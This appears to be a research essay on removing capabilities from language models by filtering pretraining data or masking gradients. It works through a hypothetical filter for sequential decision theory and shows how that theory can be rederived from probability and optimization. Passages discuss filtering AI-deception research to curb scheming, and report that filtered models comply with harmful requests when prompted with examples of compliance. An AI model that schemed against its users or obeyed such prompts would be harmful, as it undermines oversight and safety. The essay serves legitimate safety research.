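Either way, someone has to label the tokens, and a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers began with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so it could cover all of a phrase like "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Labelling the entire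 corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels.

The boundary between medicine and biology was partly a choice. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, mainly because medical exams cover them. It excluded psychology, public health and non-medical genetics. A different boundary would produce a different filter and different losses in biology.

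### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the text of medical papers. They calculated that an unfiltered model could predict this text as well as the largest model trained with token removal while using about one 7,000th of the compute, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

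The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. By this measure, the model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. After document filtering, it did about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the trend below the range they tested.

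The slowdown was greater for larger models. This is encouraging for filtering, because a common worry is that better models will need fewer examples and so learn more from whatever the filter misses. But the researchers warn that the trend could reverse, and that sufficiently capable models might learn a great deal from a few missed samples. Their largest model was small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment can't show whether the trend reverses in more capable models.

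Testing models on text prediction also favours token filtering, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will predict them badly even if it has learned some medicine from the surrounding text. The researchers therefore also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in the other sciences or the humanities.

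They also asked the models common health questions and had another language model judge the answers. After token filtering, answers were at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One model, asked how adults get botulism, attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat and gave temperatures in degrees. These models used the everyday meanings of words they had still learned, and their answers did not indicate that any knowledge was missing.

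When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they used it from the start. They conclude from this that if knowledge is fairly quick to acquire when good text is available, a developer could train one filtered model for the public and then teach the missing subject to a copy for trusted users.

### How accurate the labels have to be

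Even the best token classifier disagreed with the researchers' own labels about 11% of the time. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly switched some of the classifier's labels from medical to non-medical or the reverse. Switching 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and even small increases like this made the filter much less effective. Further errors made less difference once the labels were already bad.

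A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Suppose 20 tokens in every 100 are medical, and an imprecise filter removes 19 of them along with 32 of the other 80. That leaves 1 medical token and 48 others, so medicine's share of the text falls from 20% to about 2%. The filter also discards a lot of useful text, but a large enough model can learn most of what it needs from the rest. When the researchers tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens, the more aggressive ones gave a better trade-off as models grew. They also made every model worse at everything, so the developer has to pay for more training.

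The labels don't need to be very detailed. The researchers trained some token classifiers on labels that applied to whole sentences or documents, and these made only slightly worse filters. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels could become more accurate than the weak one, but this didn't work for document classifiers.

Chen and colleagues found that testing a classifier before using it can be misleading. They compared several classifiers using the F1 score, which combines how much of the unwanted text a classifier catches with how much of what it catches is really unwanted. A perfect score is 1. A large language model given written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller, specially trained model scored 0.94. But a filter that used the large model to check the small one's decisions did not reduce the trained model's knowledge of weapons, and its score on weapons questions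 rose slightly. The small model worked better alone. The researchers suggest that the test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough.

Even with better labels, a classifier detects text about a subject, while a developer wants to remove whatever text makes a model good at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the two can differ, since some text may improve an ability without containing any of the knowledge the classifier detects. In medicine, the difference was small enough for the filter to work.

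### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has been less successful against bad behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build safety into models from the start, partly by filtering out harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily two of the resulting models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, could be made to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply than the unfiltered one, and it complied considerably more often when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

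To explain the difference, they distinguish knowledge from *propensity*, a tendency to behave in a certain way. They hypothesize that filtering works against knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model can't work out the name of a particular viral gene from general reading. But it can be rude, or agree to a harmful request, without any special information, so removing a small set of documents wouldn't prevent such behaviour. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognize and avoid it.

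The hypothesis fits the results, but the comparison behind it is not well controlled. The models tested for compliance had 1.7 billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions, while the biology models had four times as many parameters and no such training. The filters and tests also differed. A cleaner experiment would filter the same corpus twice, once to remove a fact and once to remove a tendency, and compare the results.

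A result from Rathi and Radford helps separate the two. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The researchers think it only had to tell words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, which supports this explanation. Recognizing toxic text is harder because toxic sentences are mostly made of ordinary words.

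The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to filter training data to make an AI less likely to scheme. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work. They think this might make a model both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. If the hypothesis is right, filtering is more likely to reduce the capability than the inclination. A theorem about planning would count as knowledge, but skill at planning is harder to classify because it is neither a precise fact nor a mere tendency, and neither experiment tested anything like it.

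### Recall and reasoning

These experiments tested whether a model could recall facts, predict text and answer questions, but not whether it could rederive what the filter had removed.

The models had little opportunity to do so. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and when the choices were hidden, the test only compared the probabilities the models gave to four answers. The models that took the medical exams had learned to reply with a single letter. Neither test let a model write out an argument, notice a mistake and try again. The models were also weak. The unfiltered biology model scored about 45% on a broad exam of school and university subjects, where guessing gives 25%, so it would probably have failed at a long derivation in any subject.

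The questions were poorly suited to the purpose, because many ask for laboratory facts that reasoning can't supply. For example, one asks which of several gene-delivery viruses can infect both dividing and non-dividing cells.

Some medical questions can be answered by reasoning. If half of a drug leaves the blood every six hours, someone who has never studied pharmacology can work out that an eighth of the dose remains after eighteen hours. Comparing scores on questions like this with scores on purely factual ones would show whether a filtered model could recover what follows from the knowledge it still has. Neither study reports these scores separately.

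## Aiming a filter at sequential decision theory

Nobody appears to have published a filter for sequential decision theory. A developer could model one on the filters for biology and medicine, but would first have to decide what it should remove.

### Building the filter

Suppose the target is the theorems and algorithms, however a text words them, and not the vocabulary alone or the whole ability to plan.

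The classifiers need examples of what to remove and what to keep. The forget set could contain control textbooks, reinforcement learning papers and lecture notes on dynamic programming. The retain set should include many texts that a classifier could mistake for this material, such as papers on sequence alignment, statistics lessons on expected value and court rulings about insurance policies. A classifier trained only to distinguish control theory from unrelated subjects like cooking will make many mistakes on economics.

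The next step is a blocklist. "Markov decision process", "Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman" and "value iteration" would easily pass the biology filter's test, because they rarely appear outside texts that use the theory. "Pontryagin" probably would too, because Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle is one of the main theorems of optimal control, although he was also a topologist and "Pontryagin duality" is unrelated to control. "Policy", "reward", "state", "control" and "agent" would all fail. Some pairs of everyday words fall in between. "Reward function" is fairly distinctive, but "optimal policy" also appears in articles about interest rates.

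The biology filter runs its document classifier only on text that its blocklist flags. The same setup here would miss a large amount of text that teaches the theory without using its terms. The developer would have to run the document classifier on the whole corpus, and then run a token classifier on the documents that remain.

### Three invented passages

The first passage comes from an imaginary article about a hospital:

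> The clinic has six dialysis machines and eleven patients. We model each morning's choice as a Markov decision process and solve it by value iteration. Patients whose potassium is above 6 go first, regardless of the model's output.

The second is from a farming magazine:

> A grower can sell her pears today for $950 or wait a week. Next week they will fetch $1,200 if the cannery opens, which has a three in four chance, and $400 if it doesn't. Waiting is worth $1,000 on average, so she should turn down the $950. For the same reason, she should have turned down anything under $1,000 last week.

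The third is a news item:

> The state has changed its policy on insurance agents. Agents who report fraud will receive a reward, and a new board will control the fund.

| Passage | Blocklist (two distinctive terms) | Document classifier | Token classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | removes the article | probably keeps it, if the rest is about dialysis | removes five words or a little more |
| Pears | keeps it | probably keeps it | finds no obvious words to remove |
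| Insurance | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

The pear passage contains the most theory, and all three filters would probably leave it in. It works backwards from next week to this week, and then to last week, using the expected value of waiting each time. It uses the vocabulary of a farming magazine. If a developer added passages like this to the forget set, the document classifier might learn to catch some of them. The token classifier would still have little to mark, because the sentences teach the theory only in combination. It could delete "waiting is worth $1,000 on average", but the same phrase would be harmless in a lesson on averages.

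The insurance passage contains all five of the everyday words in two sentences. A blocklist that included them would remove the passage, along with much of the world's news. Classifiers can avoid this mistake by using context. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a classifier built on two small language models, one trained to read forwards and the other backwards, so that its decision about a word can depend on the text on either side. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on medical tokens in web pages, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a general-purpose model.

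### What the errors add up to

The figures in this example are assumed. Of 100 million documents, 0.5% contain the theory, which is near the top of the range estimated earlier for web text. The classifier catches 95% of those documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

There are then 500,000 target documents, of which the filter removes 475,000 and misses 25,000. It also removes 995,000 documents unrelated to the theory, about two-thirds of everything it removes.

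The theory's share of the corpus falls from one document in 200 to about one in 4,000. At DCLM-baseline's average of about 1,460 tokens per document, the missed documents still contain about 36 million tokens, as much text as 120 long textbooks. The filter would mostly miss documents like the pear article, which explain the method without naming it.

A filter that removes 1% of the innocent documents overall can remove a much larger share in subjects close to the target, where false alarms are most common. Suppose 2 million of the innocent documents are about statistics, economics and other neighbouring subjects, and three-quarters of the false alarms come from them. The filter would then remove about 746,000 of those documents, or 37%.

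The totals also depend on how broadly the developer defines the target:

| Definition of the target | Target documents | Removed | Missed | Innocent documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named theorems and algorithms only (0.05%) | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 999,500 |
| The theory in any wording (0.5%) | 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 995,000 |
| Also worked examples in other fields (5%) | 5,000,000 | 4,750,000 | 250,000 | 950,000 |
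| The same, with a weaker classifier | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,750,000 |

With the broadest definition, the filter wrongly removes slightly fewer documents, but only because the developer now counts millions of useful pages on farming, finance and ecology as targets. The first three rows also assume that the classifier stays equally accurate, which is unlikely because a broad, vague category is harder to recognize. The last row assumes that it catches 80% of the target and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, in which case the filter discards 8.75 million documents and still misses a million target documents.

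### Where the theory ends

Specialists had already written a test on dangerous biology and collected papers on the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to define it themselves. Planning theory has no equivalent, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a filter should cover finding the shortest route across a city, analysing a chess endgame or working out how much to save for retirement.

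One way to draw the boundary is to remove a result's *forget-closure*, meaning the result together with the lemmas, restatements and applications from which it could be directly inferred. The forget-closure of a viral gene's name is roughly the set of papers that mention the gene. The Bellman equation's includes the pear article, the savings problem in economics and the rule that one can calculate an average in stages. That last rule is elementary probability, and nobody would want a scientific model without it, so the developer has to leave some of the forget-closure in the corpus.

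The sciences a developer wants to keep use the methods the developer wants to remove. A model that can schedule treatments or manage a fishery can already choose actions in sequence. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call such capabilities *entangled* and point out that it may be impossible to remove one without harming the other. The problem also exists in biology but is less severe, because someone can know a great deal of biology without knowing how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous.

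Researchers who filtered text about AI and computer security ran into similar boundary problems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied whether text about AI affects how models behave. The researchers removed documents that discuss AI systems, using keyword patterns with some added logic. They chose to catch nearly all such documents and accept many false positives, and the filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The resulting models did about as well on capability tests as the study's other models. The researchers considered the filter too crude for commercial training, but it suited their study because they only needed to be confident that most of the AI text was gone.

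*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built its set of cybersecurity papers from three whole arXiv categories: cryptography and security, networking, and operating systems. This is easy and gives every paper a clear label, but it counts a paper on scheduling processor time as cybersecurity. The same method would work badly for planning theory, because most of the sampled titles in arXiv's optimization and control listing were about something else, and the listing contains hardly any ecology, which also uses planning theory.

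Rathi and Radford suggest instead selecting text by its measured effect on a model. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's performance on some test. If the test consisted of new planning problems, such a method might pick out the pear article without anyone having to define the theory. But it might also pick out the chess games and heist novels that teach planning in passing. The developer would then know more precisely what they would have to give up to remove the ability.

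### The case for a narrow filter

The named theorems and algorithms are much easier to remove than everything that resembles them. The phrase "Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation" has only one common meaning, and a classifier could recognize the formula as well. In the narrowest row of the table, 95% of the discarded documents were false alarms, but only because the example kept the false alarm rate at 1%. With terms this distinctive, the rate could be far lower. At 0.01%, the filter would wrongly remove fewer than 10,000 documents.

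Token filtering would reduce the damage further. The clinic article would lose "Markov decision process" and "value iteration" and keep everything about dialysis. Many scientific papers likewise mention the theory only in a sentence or two on methods. Rathi and Radford found with medicine that filtering tokens preserved more neighbouring knowledge than filtering documents, for the same amount of forgetting. Token filtering need not require much labelled data either. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on 8.2 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with a training corpus.

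A narrow filter may also be enough if the developer's aim is limited. A developer might want a chemistry assistant that can't supply the standard methods for training an autonomous agent, so that anyone who needed them, including the assistant itself, would have to work them out or look them up. Removing the named algorithms and their code would serve that aim, even if the assistant could still advise a pear grower. It would do little to address the fear that the assistant will plan against its users.

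### Training methods that tolerate missed labels

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. Cloud and colleagues designed gradient routing to reduce that dependence by controlling where in a model the knowledge is stored.

At each training step, software calculates changes to every weight, called *gradients*, that would have made the model predict the text better. Normally any text can change any weight. With gradient routing, developers mask some of the gradients so that text they have labelled as unwanted mainly changes one chosen region of the network. After training, they delete that region.

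Training on labelled text has an advantage over discarding it because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once this training has built useful machinery in the chosen region, that machinery also helps to predict similar unlabelled text. The prediction errors on the unlabelled text shrink, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

One experiment routed only the word "California" to a single position in the internal activity of a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed there.

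Researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests, which they identified by words like "tree" and "woodland". When they labelled all the forest stories, data filtering made the removal hardest to undo by retraining. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the other stories.

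They also routed twenty words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the region badly damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little training on general text, then retrained it on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. The model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, ended up 0.182 higher on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when the twenty words were left out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than the words on the list.

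Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and named their version *selective gradient masking*. They reserve the weights in a few of the model's components for the unwanted subject. When they have confidently labelled a text as unwanted, they update only the reserved weights. When they are confident a text is harmless, they switch those weights off so that the model learns to work without them. They train the whole model as usual on all other text, then set the reserved weights to zero at the end.

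To measure how much missed text matters, they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. The ratio of these two numbers, the leakage rate, is about 0.007. Data filtering has a rate of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. For their largest model, with 64 million parameters, the rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and smaller models had higher rates.

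If the same rates applied to the 25,000 missed documents in the worked example, the model would learn as much from them as it normally would from 125 to 500 documents. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and a harder test gave less clear results. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each kind of text.

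| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general subjects because they used the saved training time on those subjects. The strict filter caused very little extra forgetting but seriously damaged neighbouring subjects, which is a reason to avoid a broad filter for planning theory. Masking removed the most biology and did less damage than the strict filter, though still a considerable amount.

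The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model trained with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million. Shilov and colleagues expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to someone who supplies the missing information in the prompt. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

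Roland and colleagues extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including cybersecurity. An operator can switch a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With a module for planning theory, a reactor engineer could use a version that includes control theory while the public used one without it. In a test on models with 400 million parameters, with half the labels missing, the restricted version predicted the restricted text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. Small models' predictions in any subject depend mostly on general knowledge of the language, so the 60% overstates how much knowledge of the subject remained. The gap between restricted and unrestricted versions was wider in the larger models,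 which had complete labels.

These results may not carry over to planning theory. In the forest, Spanish and half-label tests, the researchers left out labels at random, so the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. A filter for planning theory would miss text systematically, catching the control textbook but not the pear article. The virology test is more similar because it used twenty words to represent a whole subject, but most virology papers contain some of those words. The pear article shares a pattern of reasoning with a control textbook, but no technical terms.

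Whether absorption would work in that case depends on how the model represents the pattern. If it uses the same mechanism for pears and rockets, labelling the textbooks might cause what it learns from the pear article to be stored in the removable region too, and deleting that region would also make the model worse at economics and ecology. If it uses separate mechanisms, the deletion wouldn't harm its economics or ecology, but the model would still be able to plan. A developer could find out by routing only text that uses the theory's own terms, deleting the region, and testing the model on problems about savings and foraging birds.

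Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows how easily a method can remove something other than planning. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on a small grid where it could walk to a diamond or to a ghost, and routed the two behaviours to separate modules. With the ghost module switched off, the agent headed for diamonds, even though the researchers had told the training process which square the agent reached in only a small fraction of cases. Switching off the module removed a destination but not the agent's ability to find its way across the grid, which the diamond module had also learned.

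## Deriving the theory from probability, calculus of variations and optimization

If a filter removed every text on sequential decision theory but left the textbooks on probability, calculus and optimization, someone with those textbooks could derive the theory's main results in a few pages. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) requires only calculus, linear algebra and probability. It reaches the Euler–Lagrange equations, the basic result of the calculus of variations, on page 122 and the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation on page 144. The next chapter covers reinforcement learning.

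A model trained on filtered text would lack the guide that Ye's readers have. How much that matters depends on which steps follow routinely from known facts and which need a new idea.

A small factory can serve as a test case. A working machine earns 10 a year and has an even chance of breaking by the end of the year. The owner of a broken machine can spend a year repairing it at a cost of 5, or leave it idle at no cost. Money a year from now counts for 0.9 of its face value.

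### Replacing the tail of a plan

Deriving the Bellman equation for a problem with a last step requires two facts about averages. One is that we can calculate an average in stages, by averaging the outcomes that follow each first result and then averaging those averages. The other is that raising some of the numbers in an average can't lower it.

Take any plan for n steps that starts in state s with action a. Averaging in stages, the plan is worth

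r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (worth of the rest of the plan from s′)

where γ is the discount factor. The rest of the plan is itself a plan for n − 1 steps, so it is worth at most Vₙ₋₁(s′), the value of the best such plan. If we replace it with the best one, the total can't fall. Only the first action then remains to be chosen:

Vₙ(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) )

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) calls the idea behind the replacement the principle of optimality. The argument also proves that remembering the past doesn't help the player, because the best way to continue from s′ is the same however the player got there.

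With one year left, repairing the machine costs 5 and earns nothing, so the owner should leave it idle. A broken machine is then worth 0 and a working one 10. With two years left, repair gives −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, which is more than the 0 from leaving the machine idle, so the owner should repair it.

The proof assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards. Suppose instead that the owner wants the best chance of finishing with at least 20. The best tail then depends on how much money the owner already has, so the replacement no longer works unless the state includes that amount.

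### Problems with no last step

If the factory never closes, there is no last year to work back from. The reader can instead guess a value for every state and apply the Bellman equation to the guesses repeatedly, which is value iteration.

Each round brings any two sets of guesses closer together. If they differ by at most 1 in every state, then their averages over the next state also differ by at most 1, and discounting reduces that to 0.9. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen the gap. By the *contraction theorem*, a standard result in analysis also named after Stefan Banach, any operation that shrinks distances by a fixed factor leaves exactly one point unchanged, and repeating the operation leads to that point from any start. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution.

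The reader still has to show that this solution is the value of the best policy. If the guesses start at zero, n rounds give exactly the values for a problem with n years left. In the factory, all rewards after year n are together worth at most 0.9ⁿ × 100, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The n-year values therefore approach those of the endless problem.

For the factory, suppose that repair is right. Then

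V(working) = 10 + 0.9 × ( 0.5 V(working) + 0.5 V(broken) )

V(broken) = −5 + 0.9 V(working)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.145 V(working) = 7.75, so a working machine is worth about 53.4 and a broken one about 43.1. Leaving the broken machine idle for a year and then acting optimally would be worth 0.9 × 43.1, or 38.8, so repairing it is better. An owner who never repaired anything would get only 18.2 from a working machine.

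Proof-checking software records exactly what such an argument uses, because it accepts no unstated steps. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) verifies the argument for problems with finitely many states, using the proof checker Coq. It relies mainly on basic probability and the contraction theorem, which other researchers had already verified in Coq for general use. *TorchLean* (2026) extends the contraction result to continuous states, using general definitions from Mathlib, a large mathematics library for the proof checker Lean.

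### Continuous time

The calculus of variations finds the curve that makes some total as small as possible, usually by requiring that no small change to the whole curve lowers the total. To derive the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the reader has to treat the lowest possible total as a function V(x, t) of where and when the curve starts.

The cost of a path is the cost of its first moment plus the cost of the rest. For a short time h,

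V(x, t) ≈ min over u of ( L(x, u) h + V(x + f(x, u) h, t + h) )

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function by its slope, turns the last term into V + h ∂V/∂t + h ∇V · f. Subtracting V from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero leaves

−∂V/∂t = min over u of ( L(x, u) + ∇V · f(x, u) )

*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives the equation in this way. The equation can be checked with the example of a courier who is 6 km from a customer and has 3 hours to get there, with an hourly cost equal to the square of the speed. Riding steadily at 2 km an hour gives the lowest total cost, which is 12. In general, the lowest cost is x² / (T − t), where x is the distance and T − t is the time left. If the courier stands still, this cost rises at a rate of 4 an hour, so the left side of the equation is −4. The right side is the minimum of u² + 4u,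 which is also −4 and occurs at u = −2, meaning that the courier rides towards the customer at 2 km an hour.

In the classical subject the control is simply the slope of the curve, and that subject already contains an equation of almost the same form. *Problemes variationnels invariants par transformation conforme en dimension 2*, a French work on variational problems, introduces a function S for which

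L(t, y, z) ≥ ∂S/∂t + (∂S/∂y) z

for every slope z, with equality at one particular slope. If we write V = −S, this says that the smallest value of L + ∂V/∂t + (∂V/∂y) z is zero, which is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for this case. A filter that removed optimal control but kept the classical calculus of variations could therefore leave the equation in the corpus under the name Hamilton–Jacobi.

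Real controls have limits, which need extra care. Suppose someone in a corridor 20 metres long can walk at up to 1 metre a second and wants to leave by either end as soon as possible. At a distance |x| from the middle, the shortest time is V(x) = 10 − |x| seconds, and the equation becomes

0 = min over −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 of ( 1 + V′(x) u )

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives V′(x) = 0, which is wrong everywhere in the corridor. The best speed is at the edge of the permitted range, where that derivative need not be zero. The ordinary test for a best curve needs small changes of speed in both directions, which are impossible there. *On Optimality Conditions in Control Theory* (2016) describes the remedy, *needle variations*, which Karl Weierstrass founded in the classical calculus of variations. The test is to change the control to any other permitted value for a very brief interval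 and check that the total cost doesn't fall. Applying it at every moment of the path leads to Pontryagin's maximum principle.

The middle of the corridor causes a different problem. Both exits are equally close, so V has a kink there and no slope to put into the equation. The theorem in *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* covers only value functions with continuous derivatives. The reader can't ignore the kink, because many zigzag functions that are zero at both exits also satisfy the equation everywhere except at their corners. Picking out the right one requires a further theory, that of *viscosity solutions*. Someone who only wanted a good controller could avoid these difficulties by dividing time and distance into small steps and using the ordinary Bellman equation, which involves no derivatives.

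### Two linear programs

Constrained optimization is another way to solve the factory problem. A *linear program* finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and many businesses use these programs to plan production.

The maximum in the Bellman equation is at least as large as every option, so the values must satisfy one inequality for each state and action:

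V(working) ≥ 10 + 0.45 V(working) + 0.45 V(broken)

V(broken) ≥ −5 + 0.9 V(working)

V(broken) ≥ 0.9 V(broken)

Any numbers that satisfy all three inequalities are at least as high as the true values, because applying the inequalities year after year adds up the rewards of any policy the owner follows. The lowest such numbers are the true values. Minimizing V(working) gives 53.4 and 43.1 again, and the two sides are equal in the first two inequalities but not in the third.

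A second linear program finds the best policy without using a value function. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) explains its central notion, the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a machine that starts out working, let w, r and i be the years spent working, under repair and idle, with a year that is n years away counting as 0.9ⁿ. The owner then solves

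maximize 10w − 5r

subject to w = 1 + 0.9 (0.5w + r) and r + i = 0.9 (0.5w + i)

with none of the three below zero. The constraints only require that every machine entering a state came from somewhere. The solution is w = 6.90, r = 3.10 and i = 0, for a total of 53.4.

Each linear program has a *dual*, another program built from prices on its constraints, and these two are duals of each other. The price on the working constraint is 53.4, which is how much the total would rise if one more machine started out working. The price on the broken constraint is 43.1. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the value function consists of these *shadow prices*. A reader who had never seen the Bellman equation could therefore set up the second program by counting visits, give it to a standard solver and get the value function along with the answer.

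The two programs also show how far a bad policy falls short. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves, for problems with a last step, that the total shortfall is the sum over all actions of the number of visits to each action times that action's own shortfall. The same rule holds for the factory. Idling is worse than repairing by 43.1 − 38.8, or about 4.31. An owner who never repairs spends 8.18 discounted years idle, and 8.18 × 4.31 is about 35.3, the difference between 53.4 and 18.2 before rounding.

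Counting visits also makes it easy to add a limit on repair. Limiting repair to 2 discounted years, with the constraint r ≤ 2, lowers the total to 40.9. The best policy is then to repair a broken machine at random, about 41% of the time. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) gives the general rule for computing a policy from such a solution, which is to divide the visits to each state-action pair by all the visits to that state.

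### Prices along a path

Optimal control of a predictable system often requires only one good path, and *Lagrange multipliers* are enough to find it. They turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding each constraint to the objective, weighted by a multiplier λ.

*A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the calculation. The task is to maximize the sum of rewards r(x, u) plus a final reward R(x_T), and the constraints are the laws of motion, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). Adding the constraints at price λ and setting the derivative with respect to each state to zero gives

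λ_t = ∂r/∂x + (∂f/∂x) λ_{t+1}, with λ_T = ∂R/∂x

The designer solves this *adjoint equation* backwards in time, starting from the marginal value of the final state. The derivative with respect to each control, ∂r/∂u + (∂f/∂u) λ_{t+1}, then shows whether increasing that control slightly would help.

Suppose a fish farmer can sell some stock each month, and whatever is left grows by 10% before the next sale. Any fish left in two months will sell for $5 a kilo. A kilo kept until then is therefore worth $5.50 next month and $6.05 now, so the farmer should sell now only for more than $6.05 a kilo.

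*An Optimal Control Perspective on Classical and Quantum Physical Systems* (2020) connects these multipliers to the value function. The multiplier at a given state is the derivative of the best achievable total with respect to that state, so someone who found the multipliers first could then discover the value function. But the multiplier conditions can also hold on paths that aren't the best available, and they give a plan for only one starting point, which doesn't cover what to do if chance moves the system off the planned path.

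### Learning without the odds

Reinforcement learning also needs *stochastic approximation*, which Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951. This method finds the point where an average is zero when only noisy samples are available. After each sample, the estimate moves a small step in the direction the sample indicates. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise shrinks to zero. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

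The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is the condition that r + γV(s′) − V(s) averages zero in every state s, where γ is the discount factor. Solving this equation by stochastic approximation gives the temporal-difference update.

Suppose the factory owner estimates the value of a working machine at 50 and a broken one at 40, and uses a step α of 0.1. The machine runs for a year, earns 10 and breaks. This sample gives a value of 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the estimate falls to 49.6, which is further from the true 53.4 because the owner was unlucky. If the machine had survived, the sample would have been 55 and the estimate would have risen to 50.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the new estimate is 50.05 on average, slightly closer to the true value.

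Learning the best policy takes another idea. In the equation for V, the maximum is outside the average, so the owner can't evaluate it from one sample without knowing the odds. *Q-learning* keeps a separate value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which puts the maximum inside the average:

Q(s, a) = average of ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

A single sample now gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. Suppose the owner's estimates for a broken machine are 40 for repairing and 35 for idling, and the owner leaves it idle for a year. The sample is 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the estimate for idling rises from 35 to 35.1. The owner makes this update as though they will take the best action next, whatever they actually do.

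Proving that these updates converge to the right answer is much harder than writing them down. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published convergence proofs with serious gaps, including a peer-reviewed one whose main result was wrong. Zhang used Lean to verify convergence for Q-learning and for a version of temporal-difference learning that estimates values from features of the state. The proof covers finitely many states and a fixed way of choosing actions that keeps trying everything.

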